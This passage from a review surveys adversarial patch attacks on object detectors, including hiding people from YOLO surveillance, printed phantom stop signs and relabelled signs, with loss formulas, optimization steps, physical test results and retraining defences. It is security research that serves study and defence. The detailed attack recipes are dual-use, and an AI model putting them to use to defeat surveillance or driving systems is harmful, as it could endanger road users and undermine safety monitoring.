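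A defence can also remove the context when the detector runs. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) covers the image on one side of a horizontal or vertical line, runs the detector on what is left, and repeats this for both sides of a series of lines. If a line separates the patch from the object, one of these runs includes the object and none of the patch. This makes it possible to prove that no patch of a given size can hide certain objects. DetectorGuard, the earlier method, could guarantee detection of only about 30% of VOC objects and 10% of COCO objects, even against a single distant patch that covered 1% of the image. ObjectSeeker raised the number of objects with guaranteed detection two- to sixfold.

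Context can cause detectors to miss objects even without an attacker. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that changes objects' surroundings in a controlled way, found that suppressed predictions were a consistent type of failure.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few studies have tested off-object patches on current detectors. The clearest recent comparison, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), still uses YOLOv3, fine-tuned to detect cars from above. It compares a patch on the car's roof with strips on the ground along two or three sides of the car.

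| Digital test, mAP | Computed patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| On the roof | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Strips on three sides | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Strips on two sides | 10.9 | 39.7 |

The strips reduced mAP nearly as much as the roof patch. But strips with a random pattern on three sides halved it, from 56.2 to 27.3, so more than half of the total fall did not depend on the computed pattern. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to optimization. Their objectness measurements are better evidence for this than mAP. The computed strips lowered the objectness of detected cars by 86% on average, and the random ones by 21%. Suppressing a car with strips that frame it at close range is still much easier than doing so with a patch in a far corner.

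The order changed when the patches were printed and filmed from about 40 metres up. Roof patches reduced the detector's average objectness score to between 20% and 34% of its original value, while strips around the car reduced it to 43% in one trial and 75% in the other. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, whereas strips on the ground easily shift out of position. The strips had only two trials. The table of results also cites a 2022 study, so the footage may be older than the paper.

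*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) ran the DPatch attack on a newer detector, YOLOv11. The detector's confidence in a cup fell by 100% in both settings tested, and its confidence in a potted plant fell by 100% in one and 33% in the other. Each figure covers a single target object, so the results do not show whether a patch can suppress every object in a scene.

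The larger comparisons concentrate on patches placed on the object. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors and defines a patch attack on a detector as one that places the patch on an object. A defence could do well in such a benchmark and still rely on context as heavily as YOLOv2 did.

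## Detector experiments: patches that hide the object carrying them

A patch on an object can hide it more easily than a patch elsewhere in the scene, because it also replaces pixels that the detector would otherwise use as direct evidence. An off-object patch can act only through the detector's use of context. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) used an on-object patch to hide people from YOLOv2. The person holds the printed patch, a square about 40 centimetres wide, in front of the body.

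Earlier attacks of this kind had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People vary in clothes, build and pose, may face the camera or turn away, and have no fixed spot for a patch. The attacker also controls less of a person's appearance. As Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, a pattern can cover a whole stop sign, while a patch on a person leaves the face, hands and legs uncovered.

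### How Thys and colleagues computed the patch

The attack needs photographs of people but no annotations. Thys and colleagues first ran YOLOv2 on INRIA Person, a dataset of mostly full-length pedestrians, and kept the box it drew around each person. The patch started as random colours. They randomly rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, rescaled it, added noise and changed its brightness and contrast, then pasted it into the centre of every box. They updated the patch by gradient descent on batches of these images.

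Thys and colleagues preferred INRIA to COCO because COCO's annotators marked even a single hand as a person, which leaves no consistent place for a patch. Since the detector supplies the boxes, an attacker could also use footage from the place where the patch will be used. The researchers presume this would produce a better patch for that scene.

The loss has three parts:

L = L_obj + α · L_nps + β · L_tv.

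The first part is the attack itself. In the notation of Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, it is

L_obj = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ),

where pᵢ is the objectness score of candidate box i. The other two parts help the patch survive printing and filming. The non-printability score adds up, over all pixels p of the patch, the distance to the nearest colour c in a set C of colours that a printer can produce:

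L_nps = Σ_p min_{c ∈ C} |p − c|.

A pixel with a printable colour adds nothing. The total variation measures how abruptly the colours change between neighbouring pixels:

L_tv = Σ_{i,j} √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² ).

If a pixel differs by 0.3 from one of these neighbours and by 0.4 from the other, it adds 0.5. A uniform area adds nothing, so this term favours smooth patches over noisy ones. Thys and colleagues set the weights α and β by trial and error.

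### Objectness, class score or both

YOLOv2 keeps a box only if the product of its objectness and class probability is high enough, so an attacker can aim to lower either factor or the product itself. Thys and colleagues computed patches for all three goals and tested them on held-out INRIA images, with a patch of random noise as a control.

| Patch | Recall at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
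| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimizes the "person" class score | 77.58% |
| Minimizes objectness × class score | 39.31% |
| Minimizes objectness | 26.46% |

Thys and colleagues used the boxes that YOLOv2 drew on the clean test images as the ground truth, so recall without a patch is 100% by construction. The other figures give the share of those detections that remained when a patch was present. This method has the advantage of not crediting the attack for people YOLOv2 would have missed anyway, but it also counts any object that YOLOv2 mistook for a person, such as a lamp post, as a person.

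Covering part of the body with the noise patch caused a drop of about 13 points. The drop was 61 points larger with the objectness patch, but only 10 points larger with the class-score patch.

The class score is a difficult target partly because YOLOv2's class probabilities for a box add up to one, so the search can lower the probability of "person" only by raising that of another class. Thys and colleagues found that the detector tended to give their patches another label from COCO. One patch, optimized to minimize the product of the class and objectness scores, looked like a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" class seemed to outscore "person". They expected such a patch to transfer poorly to a detector whose training data contain no teddy bears.

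A patch that only changes an object's label still leaves a box around the object. Mislabeling a person may be enough to avoid an alarm that reacts only to people, but *DetectorGuard* argues that mislabeling matters less for driving, because a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian can still stop.

The product did worse than objectness alone, which is surprising because YOLOv2 compares the product with the threshold. Perhaps the search sometimes settled on changing the class, which works poorly by itself. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, found evidence that lowering objectness and changing the class also conflict. In their Grad-CAM maps for the "person" probability on images with patches of this type, most of the hottest points were on the patches, as if the patches were strong evidence for a person. For 50.3% of patch pixels, a change that lowered objectness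 raised the Grad-CAM score, compared with 7.93% of other pixels.

Liang and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that the patch confuses the detector by introducing phantom people in front of the real one. As a defence, they coloured the 15% of pixels with the highest scores grey before running YOLO. The detector then found 46 of 50 people it had missed, and still found all 50 people in images without a patch. However, they could also compute patches that hid people while keeping these scores low, so the high scores are a by-product of the original method and an attack doesn't need them.

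Later attacks also used the product. *AdvART* (2023) minimizes its highest value in each image and ignores the other boxes to save time.

### Why every box on the person has to fall

A detector usually produces many overlapping candidates for one person. Suppose there are three, with a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Candidate box | No patch | Patch lowers only the best box | Patch lowers all three |
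|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Final result | A detected | B detected | no detection |

Suppose a detector draws three overlapping boxes, A, B and C, around one person, and A has the highest score. Non-maximum suppression normally removes B and C as duplicates of A. If the patch lowers only A's score, the detector keeps B instead, so the person disappears only when all three scores fall below the threshold of 0.4. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason detectors are harder to fool than classifiers.

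A loss that contains only the highest box score can still work because the search takes many steps. Once the highest-scoring box has fallen below the next-highest, the next step lowers that second box's score instead. But each step uses only one box per image, so if a photograph shows several people, the patches on the other people don't influence that step.

Wu and colleagues instead put all boxes into the loss at once. If Sᵢ is the raw score of box i, with positive values for an object and negative values for none, they minimize

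E [ Σᵢ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)² ]

over random images and transformations, plus a small smoothness penalty. For boxes with scores of 2, 1, −0.5 and −3, the derivatives are 6, 4, 1 and 0. The search pushes hardest on the most confident box, but also lowers the next two. It ignores the last, because a score below −1 is already safely negative and lowering it further would waste the patch's limited capacity.

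### What the smoothness and printability terms contribute

The measurements do not clearly show that the two extra terms weaken the patch in a digital test, even though the terms restrict it and would be expected to help only after printing. Bagley and colleagues tested patches against YOLOv2 on the INRIA dataset, again treating the detections on clean images as ground truth. Average precision (AP) was 92.23 with a random patch, 24.97 with a patch made by Thys and colleagues' method, and 44.60 with a patch computed without the printability term.

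The comparison suggests that the printability term did little harm. It does not establish that the term makes a patch stronger, because it includes only one patch of each kind, and two runs of the same search can produce different patterns.

Bagley and colleagues also set the weight of the smoothness term to either 2.5 or 0 and found a negligible difference in the digital tests. But these patches already had a coarse structure, which left less fine noise for the smoothness term to remove. At every step of the search, an algorithm grouped neighbouring pixels of similar colour into clusters and gave each cluster its average colour. Each pixel then received the average gradient of its cluster.

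When a patch is seen from farther away, neighbouring pixels blend and fine patterns disappear. Clustering creates larger areas of one colour, which should survive this better. A version with 3,600 clusters lowered AP to 16.28, while patches with fewer than 1,000 clusters had little effect. Clustering a patch only after the search gave an AP of 30.64, a weaker attack than the same patch without clustering. Bagley and colleagues chose the 3,600-cluster version after trying a wide range of settings, which may have given it an advantage over the single patch made by the older method.

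Wu and colleagues needed the smoothness term because their program shrinks a high-resolution patch before pasting it, and the shrinking step hardly ever uses some of the pixels. Without the term, those pixels would keep their random starting colours.

### Faster R-CNN

Thys and colleagues' patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, but an attacker with white-box access can compute a patch directly on that detector. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) maximized the detector's whole training loss, which is the sum of four terms, one for boxes and one for classes at each of its two stages. Wu and colleagues attacked only the objectness scores of the first stage, the region proposal network.

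An attack on the first stage of a two-stage detector has to keep a person's proposals from reaching the second stage. Lowering a proposal's score from 0.9 to 0.3 achieves nothing if the proposal still ranks among the 300 that advance.

Wu and colleagues computed patches on 10,000 COCO photographs of people and tested them on two versions of YOLO and two of Faster R-CNN. The controls included a plain grey patch and part of a Georges Seurat painting that resembled the YOLOv2 patch.

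| AP for people | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN, one feature map | Faster R-CNN, feature pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 63.6 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Grey patch | 48.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| Seurat | 43.4 | 62.6 | 47.9 | 51.6 |
| Patch computed on the same detector | 10.7 | 17.8 | 24.5 | 23.5 |

The computed patches lowered all four detectors' scores by similar amounts, between 53 and 64 points. The grey patch alone lowered Faster R-CNN's scores by about 32 points, twice as much as YOLO's. The computed pattern therefore accounts for a further 37 and 48 points on the two YOLO versions, but only 21 and 26 on the two versions of Faster R-CNN, a difference that would be hidden without the grey control.

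Even these smaller figures may understate what a patch can do to Faster R-CNN. The patch computed on the feature-pyramid version lowered its score to 23.5, but the YOLOv2 patch lowered it slightly further, to 21.5, so the white-box search had not found the most effective pattern.

Wu and colleagues also tested how specific an objectness patch is to people by pasting patches onto objects from all 20 PASCAL VOC classes. A patch computed to hide people lowered the AP for television sets from 75.4 to 12.4, while the grey patch lowered it to 61.8. This supports Thys and colleagues' view that an objectness patch depends less on the class. For many other classes the test showed little, because the grey patch alone caused most of the drop in AP. For dogs, it lowered AP from 84.9 to 7.4.

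### Detectors without objectness or duplicate removal

Some detectors, such as YOLOv10, have no objectness score and give each box only a score per class. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) minimized YOLOv10's raw confidence in the "person" class instead.

This hinders an attack less than the weak result for class scores on YOLOv2 might suggest. YOLOv10 computes the probability of each class separately, with a sigmoid function. The probabilities need not add up to one, so a patch can lower "person" without raising "teddy bear". The YOLOv2 result also doesn't rule out every attack on class scores, since Wu and colleagues attacked one-stage detectors through a score they describe as the strength of the "person" class.

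YOLOv10 also works without non-maximum suppression. During training it has two output heads. One learns to produce several boxes for each object, as older YOLO versions do, and the other learns to produce a single box. The second head is enough at inference because it should produce no duplicates to remove. Bayer and colleagues attacked the confidence scores of both heads.

In the example with three boxes, the second head would ideally give A a score of 0.80 and leave B and C near zero. Lowering A's score might then be enough to hide the person. But the head still computes scores for the neighbouring positions, and a change to the image could raise one of them. The attacker therefore has to keep every candidate below the threshold, although fewer start above it.

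DETR, too, has neither objectness nor non-maximum suppression. In *DisPatch*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) retrained Thys and colleagues' attack on three detectors and tested the resulting patches on INRIA. Without any defence, mAP changed as follows.

| Detector | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.910 | 0.498 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.963 | 0.510 |
| DETR | 0.945 | 0.656 |

DETR lost 29 points, while the other two detectors lost 41 and 45. DETR also kept the highest mAP under two other types of attack. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) found a similar order in black-box tests of five detectors, where a DETR-type model was the most robust and Tiny-YOLOv4 was the least.

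These comparisons may favour DETR because the attack was developed in work on YOLO. Lovisotto and colleagues' attack on attention scores cut one DETR version's mAP to nearly zero. They fitted each patch to a single image, so their figures can't be compared directly with these, but the result makes it unlikely that DETR's design protects it in general. Ma and colleagues also did not test a noise or grey patch as a control, so part of each drop may come from covering the person.

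### Recent white-box results on newer YOLO versions

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that an attack on a single score lets other parts of the detector compensate. Their method, TriPatch, minimizes three quantities together, along with a penalty that keeps the patch's colours and brightness within a realistic range. The first is the average confidence of all "person" boxes above a threshold. The second is the overlap between those boxes and the real people, weighted by confidence, so that the search moves boxes off the person as well as weakening them. The third concerns pairs of confident boxes i and j:

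average of log(1 + e^(IoUᵢⱼ − τ)) · cᵢ · cⱼ,

where c is a box's confidence and τ the overlap limit of non-maximum suppression.

Yan and colleagues say the third term makes confident boxes suppress each other, but the formula does not seem to do this. The term grows with overlap, so minimizing it pushes boxes apart, and non-maximum suppression removes fewer boxes when they overlap less. Lowering the confidences can also reduce the term, which is probably how it helps. In their tests on YOLOv5, leaving out any of the three terms weakened the attack.

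In the comparison of TriPatch with Thys and colleagues' method on the INRIA dataset, the detections on clean images serve as ground truth, so mAP without a patch is 100.

| mAP with a patch computed on the same detector | Thys and colleagues' method | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66 | 0.89 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.39 | 6.19 |
| YOLOv8 | 16.24 | 7.42 |
| YOLOv9 | 15.78 | 6.95 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 28.40 |

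Newer versions of YOLO thus remain highly vulnerable to white-box patches, even those made with a method from 2019. TriPatch did better on every detector. Four runs on YOLOv5 with different random starts gave similar results.

The absolute values are less certain. For the 2019 method on YOLOv2, Bagley and colleagues measured 24.97 on the same dataset with the same kind of baseline, more than four times the 5.66 in this table. This 19-point gap is larger than the difference between the two methods on any detector in the table. Patch size, image resolution and details of the search could all contribute to it, so comparing figures from different studies gives little evidence of which method is better.

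### Patches against detectors retrained on patches

After a developer retrains a detector on images that contain patches, an attacker can compute a new patch on the retrained detector. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021) included an early test of this attack. Its defence adds a patch class to YOLOv2, so that the detector finds the patch as well as the person. The paper computed patches separately on the original and retrained detectors, then tested both kinds of patch on each detector.

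Bayer and colleagues repeated the exchange over several rounds with YOLOv10. They call the standard detector order 0 and a patch computed on it order 1. Retraining on that patch gives a detector of order 1, on which they compute a patch of order 2, and so on up to a detector of order 5. In some experiments they retrained the detector on only the newest patches, and in others on all the earlier ones too. They also compared one new patch per round with three.

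During retraining, each person in the images had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. Bayer and colleagues reason that if too many people carried patches, the detector might learn that a patch is part of a person and report people where there are none.

They tested the detectors on COCO with patches that were not used in the retraining. About half of the people carried a patch, and copies of it could also appear at random places in the scene. The standard detector had an AP of 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with plain grey patches. Retraining left both figures almost unchanged, so the detector lost little accuracy in normal use.

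Every retrained detector resisted first-order patches better than the standard detector did, but retraining gave no consistent protection against higher-order patches, which did more damage on average. In the simplest experiment, with one new patch per round and no earlier ones, computed patches lowered AP from the grey-patch level of 0.52 to about 0.42 on average and 0.36 in the worst case.

Retraining on three new patches per round helped, but a detector retrained only on the newest patches partly lost its resistance to the previous ones. For instance, the order-2 detector did worse against first-order patches than the order-1 detector. Including all earlier patches in the retraining removed this problem. Even then, retraining only partly restored accuracy when the attacker made new patches against the retrained detector.

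The experiment may underestimate the benefit of retraining, because the patches used in retraining measured 75% to 90% of the shorter side of a person's bounding box, while those in the main test measured 50%. Bayer and colleagues warn about such mismatches. They also note that different settings might have produced stronger patches, in which case the results would overstate the defence's success. Each patch took about three and a half hours to compute, and after so few rounds they could not tell whether the contest between attack and defence would settle down or continue indefinitely.

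## Detector experiments: phantom objects and wrong labels

Patches can also make a detector report things that are not in the scene. A patch on a bare wall may produce a phantom object, such as a stop sign. A patch on a real sign may leave the box in place but change the label to "person". A patch may also produce so many false boxes that the output becomes useless. Each goal needs its own loss because each depends on different numbers in the detector's output.

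### A loss for each goal

To hide an object, an attacker can lower either the objectness or the class probability of each box, but creating a phantom requires both to be high in the same box. Suppose a box on an empty wall has an objectness of 0.02 and a "stop sign" probability of 0.01, so its score is 0.0002. Maximizing this product directly would start slowly, because while the class probability stays at 0.01, raising objectness by 0.1 adds only 0.001 to the score. Giving each factor its own term in the loss therefore makes sense. The attacker also has to choose which boxes' scores to raise, normally those at the patch.

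To change a label, the attacker shifts the class probabilities and keeps objectness unchanged. If a sign's box has an objectness of 0.9 and the attack raises the probability of "person" from near zero to 0.7, the detector reports a person with a score of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the attack also lowered objectness, the detector might report no object there.

To flood a detector's output with phantom objects, a patch must produce boxes that score above the confidence threshold and overlap little enough to survive non-maximum suppression. For example, two 40-pixel-wide square boxes whose centres are 8 pixels apart horizontally share 1,280 pixels and together cover 1,920. Their IoU is 0.67, so suppression with an IoU limit of 0.45 keeps only the higher-scoring box. If both boxes shrink to a width of 8 pixels, they no longer overlap and the detector keeps both.

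### Stickers that YOLOv2 detects as stop signs

Besides hiding stop signs, Eykholt and colleagues tried what they call a creation attack. They computed a sticker meant to make YOLOv2 detect a stop sign wherever the sticker is placed, and they placed it at random locations during the search.

They describe a loss with two stages. The search first raises the objectness of a box until it passes 0.2, then concentrates on the probability of "stop sign". Their detector kept boxes with a score of at least 0.1, so an objectness of 0.2 and a class probability of 0.5 are just enough. The formula they print is different:

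J = object + (1 − object) · P(stop sign),

where "object" is 1 if the objectness exceeds 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Below the threshold, this J depends only on the class probability, and above it J is constant. That is the reverse of the description, so the formula probably contains a mistake.

The researchers stuck several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (about three metres). YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers give no separate figures for the cupboard and the wall.

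Two features of the test favoured the attack. The first is the low confidence threshold, which made hiding objects harder but makes creating phantoms easier. A phantom with a score of 0.15 counts as a success, although YOLOv2 would discard it at its default setting. The second is the use of several stickers at once. One sample frame shows four, and detecting any one of them is presumably enough for the frame to count. If the detector recognized each of four stickers independently in 32% of frames, it would recognize at least one in 79% of frames.

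Eykholt and colleagues call these results preliminary because they spent much less time optimizing the creation attack than the hiding attack. The creation attack was also more sensitive to the size of the sticker, its surroundings and the movement of the camera. They think this is because limited resources made them simulate fewer transformations during the search. The figures therefore show that a printed sticker can cause a phantom detection, but they are a poor guide to how reliable a better-optimized sticker would be.

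### A phantom stop sign at up to 25 metres

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, developed this kind of attack much further, under the name of appearing attack. They printed a poster 60 centimetres square that was meant to look like a stop sign to YOLOv3. For the grid cell n at the centre of the poster, they minimized

(1 − Cₙ) + β · Σⱼ (pₙⱼ − yⱼ)²,

where Cₙ is the objectness, pₙⱼ the probability of class j, yⱼ the value that the attacker wants for it, and β a weight. The first term creates the object and the second gives it the right label. Because the poster moves through the picture as the camera approaches, the program works out n again for each frame.

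The poster's apparent size is a harder problem. YOLOv3 predicts boxes on three grids. Zhao and colleagues attacked the finest one, which has 52 by 52 cells and finds small objects, because they expected it to be the easiest to fool, as it relies on the fewest pixels. The whole poster covers only a small part of this grid from far away, but it covers many cells from close up, where only its central part is the right size for a small object.

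They therefore nested one pattern inside another. The search updates the whole poster when it appears small in a training image, and only the centre when it appears large. The outer part never has to work at short range, but the centre has to work at both short and long range.

Zhao and colleagues filmed their adversarial poster outdoors with two phones, from angles of 0°, 30°, 45° and 60°, and counted the share of frames in which YOLOv3 reported a stop sign. On a cloudy day, the rate was over 98% at every angle from 5 to 10 metres away, and over 70% at angles up to 45° from 10 to 15 metres away. From straight ahead, it stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. On a sunny day, the poster worked well up to 15 metres and at angles up to 45°, but the success rate fell quickly beyond that distance, which they attribute to reflections.

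These rates are far higher than those of the creation attack, and the range is about eight times as long. Part of the gap may come from the poster's size and the different detector, so the gap does not measure the benefit of nesting.

Neither team asked people what they saw on the sticker or poster. This matters more for phantoms than for hidden objects, because a detector that reports a stop sign when shown a good picture of one has hardly been fooled. Brown and colleagues had a similar problem with their toaster patch and pasted in a photograph of a toaster for comparison. Phantom experiments also need evidence that people do not mistake the patch for the object.

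### A stop sign detected as a person

The main study of wrong labels is *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018), which attacked the Faster R-CNN detector. They repainted the red area of a stop sign and left the white lettering alone, so the attack altered a whole object rather than adding a patch.

Several region proposals usually cover the same sign, and a single one with the right label can undo the attack. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged the classification loss over all m proposals and minimized

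E [ (1/m) Σᵢ L(region i, target label) ] + c · (difference from a normal sign)².

E averages over random backgrounds, positions, angles and sizes. A small c allows stronger changes. Faster R-CNN prunes its proposals in a step that has no useful gradient, so at each iteration the researchers ran the first stage, kept the surviving proposals fixed and optimized only their labels. The loss has no term for moving or removing boxes.

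The researchers photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The detector's top label for the stronger "person" version was "person" in 13 of the 15 photographs (87%). For the "sports ball" version, the top label was "sports ball" in six photographs, "cake" in eight, and "stop sign" in one.

Chen and colleagues counted detections with a confidence of at least 30%, instead of the default 50%. The lower threshold makes it harder for an attacker to make the sign vanish but easier to produce a wrong label, although the paper describes it as a stricter requirement on the attacker. In four of the 13 "person" photographs, the confidence was between 41% and 49%, so the success rate would fall from 87% to 60% at the default threshold.

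They then drove towards the signs in a car park, starting about 200 feet away, with an ordinary stop sign beside each altered one as a control. The detector found the ordinary sign in every frame. The table shows the detector's output for the altered signs.

| Target label | Frames | Wrong label | Stop sign | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 1 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 284 |
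| Any wrong label | 367 | 6 | 0 | 361 |

An attack meant to change the label made the detector miss the sign entirely in more than half of the frames, and in 98% when the researchers had not chosen a particular wrong label. The results for the ordinary sign rule out distance as the sole cause. A likely reason is that a partly successful attack spreads the probability over several classes. If "stop sign" gets 25%, "person" 28%, and other classes and background share the rest, there may be no object class that reaches the 30% threshold, so the detector reports nothing. If this is the reason, an attack that aims for a particular wrong label must raise that label's probability to the threshold as well as lower the probability of "stop sign".

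The sports ball result is also a less clear case of wrong labelling than it seems. Chen and colleagues note that the altered sign looks as if someone had painted a ball in its upper right corner, and that the detector found the ball there. In those frames, the detector added a small phantom object and missed the sign, rather than relabelling the sign's own box. Their count uses the highest-scoring detection whether or not its box matches the sign, so it does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

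The choice of target also depends on size. Some classes, such as "kite", were easy to produce at a small scale, but the detector could not find a truck when the object was too small. Chen and colleagues also point out that a driving system may have no "sports ball" class, since it has little need for one. An attacker would then have fewer wrong labels to choose from, and these tests did not measure how hard it would be to produce one of them.

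### Attacks that multiply boxes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, used small boxes to defeat non-maximum suppression. For an image of width W and height H, they minimized the average over boxes of

(score − 1)² + (w · h / (W · H))²,

where w and h are the width and height of a box. The first term carries the box past the confidence threshold and the second shrinks it. They also tried a loss that minimizes the overlap of every pair of boxes directly. It took nearly twice as long per image and succeeded less often at the higher settings of attack strength. YOLOv3 has 10,647 candidate boxes for one image, and so more than 56 million possible pairs.

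YOLOv3 normally produced 812 boxes on 100 COCO photographs. After the attack, it produced 286,469, or almost 2,900 per photograph. The attack reduced mAP to zero at all but the weakest settings. Wang and colleagues also tested a softer variant of non-maximum suppression, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. It gave no protection in the single image they tested, which is unsurprising because it does not lower the scores of boxes that do not overlap.

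These digital attacks alter the whole image and use a separate search for each photograph, so they are neither patches nor universal. One version tries to change as few pixels as possible but still changed most of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that any unaltered grid cells would still produce normal detections. For the same reason, it would presumably be hard for a patch in one corner to fill the whole picture with false detections.

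Their printed poster is a true patch. They optimized it over the frames of a video and random transformations, and found that it also worked in other scenes. Indoors, the largest of three sizes worked from 0.2 to 1.8 metres away and up to 19.5° to either side, while the smallest worked only up to 1.2 metres. They reported these limits but not the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. At such short range a poster can fill much of the camera's view, so it is closer to an attack on the whole image than Zhao and colleagues' poster at 25 metres.

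An attacker may also want to slow the detector down without making the attack obvious. To do this, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, computed a single layer of universal noise that covers the whole image, rather than a patch. Their loss is designed to bring as many boxes as possible up to the confidence threshold, make the boxes small, and keep the original detections in place. Raising a box's confidence past the threshold does not reduce the loss further, so the search moves on to other boxes.

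If each round of non-maximum suppression removes only the box under examination, n boxes need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. This growth is quadratic, although Shapira and colleagues state that the work can grow factorially. The load is still heavy, since 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 13,800 need about 95 million.

The figure of 13,800 boxes comes from one test on YOLOv5, in which the detector still found 56% of the original objects. When the researchers stopped trying to preserve real detections, the number of boxes rose to 19,200 and the detector found only 18% of the original objects. With their preferred settings, processing took 45% longer and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. The slowdown was larger in a video test, where the speed fell from about 40 frames per second to 16, so each frame took about two and a half times as long. Random noise of the same strength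 did not slow the detector.

DETR and YOLOv10 don't use non-maximum suppression, so attacks can't overload that step. The original DETR also can't output thousands of boxes because it has only 100 prediction slots, although some of those could still contain phantom objects.

### Is creating an object easier than hiding one?

Eykholt and colleagues' results seem to favour hiding, which worked in 85.6% of frames in one indoor trial, compared with 25% to 79% for the creation attack. But the two attacks differed in distance, transformations and effort. Zhao and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested both kinds of attack on YOLOv3 with the same phone, on the same kinds of road and at the same speeds. They tried to hide a real stop sign by putting stickers on it. Each drive began 25 metres away.

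| Successful frames | Hiding a real sign | Creating a phantom sign |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, 6 km/h | 75% | 63% |
| Crossroad, 6 km/h | 64% | 81% |
| Straight road, 30 km/h | 72% | 76% |
| Crossroad, 30 km/h | 60% | 78% |

The phantom did better in three of the four conditions and led by about seven points on average. This is a small lead for so few drives. At 30 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in three seconds, which gives only about 90 frames at the frame rate of the other recordings.

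The attacker also had different resources in the two tests. The phantom could use all of a large poster, whereas the hiding stickers covered only 20% to 25% of the sign and had to overcome the evidence in the rest of it. Hiding had a scoring advantage that the phantom lacked, because frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign also count as successes. In a separate test, YOLOv3 detected an unaltered sign at 20 to 25 metres in 93% of frames from straight ahead but in only 72% from an angle of 60°.

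The hiding attack worked better from far away, where the detector has little evidence of a real sign, while the phantom attack worked better from close up, where the camera picks up more of its pattern. Averaging over the whole approach conceals this difference, and a different starting distance could change which attack does better on average.

A hiding attack and a phantom object that succeed in the same share of frames need not be equally dangerous. Zhao and colleagues point out that a car that recognizes a real sign only at 10 metres may be too late to stop, while a phantom that appears at 10 metres may still make it brake. A phantom may therefore need only a short run of frames, whereas a hiding attack has to keep working through most of the approach.

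The more successful attack also differed between indoors and outdoors when Zhao and colleagues ran their YOLOv3 recordings through Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that they had not used in the search. Indoors, hiding succeeded in 49.7% of frames and the phantom in 2%. Outdoors, hiding succeeded in 9% and the phantom in 56.2%. They attribute the outdoor result to Mask R-CNN being very sensitive to stop signs, but that would not explain why the phantom nearly always failed indoors. A better explanation is that the detector has learned to associate stop signs with roadsides. It should then detect both real and phantom signs more readily there, which helps the phantom and hinders hiding. This remains a hypothesis because the two recordings also differed in light and distance.

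Comparable measurements on current detectors are hard to find. In 2026, *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* still cited the targeted DPatch of 2018 as an attack that leaves the detector with "patch-only detections". Hiding patches still fool newer versions of YOLO easily, but phantom patches may not, because creating a convincing object is a different task from lowering a score. A useful test would compute both kinds of patch on the same recent detector, at equal size, and film them over the same range of distances, with an ordinary sign and a plain poster as controls.

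## Experiments that vary patch size and placement

Researchers report patch size in pixels, in centimetres, or as a percentage of the image or the object, so the figures are hard to compare.

| Patch | Measured against | Share of area |
|---|---|---|
| 42 by 42 pixels | Image of 299 by 299 pixels | 2.0% |
| 95 by 95 pixels | Image of 299 by 299 pixels | 10.1% |
| 100 by 100 pixels | Image of 416 by 416 pixels | 5.8% |
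| 120 by 120 pixels | Image of 416 by 416 pixels | 8.3% |
| Board 40 cm square | A person's box, 1.7 m by 0.5 m | 18.8% |

The 95-pixel patch covers a larger share of its image than the 120-pixel patch does, because its image is smaller. The board, which is the size that Thys and colleagues used, can't be compared directly with these patches because its figure is a share of the object, not of the image. If the person holding it has a box of 340 by 100 pixels in a 416-by-416 image, the board is 80 pixels wide and covers 3.7% of the image. If the person moves twice as far away, the board covers only 0.9% of the image but still 18.8% of the box.

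Studies of on-object patches usually scale the patch with the object, though the method varies. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) sets the patch's edge to a fixed multiple of the diagonal of the person's box. At a multiple of about 0.23, the patch matches the 40-centimetre board on the standing person but covers only 10% of a square box, such as that of someone crouching. Pixel counts can also mislead. Woo and Lee list strips 400 pixels long, but their detector takes images only 256 pixels wide, so the figure presumably describes the stored patch before the program shrinks it.

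### Over, close to and far from the object

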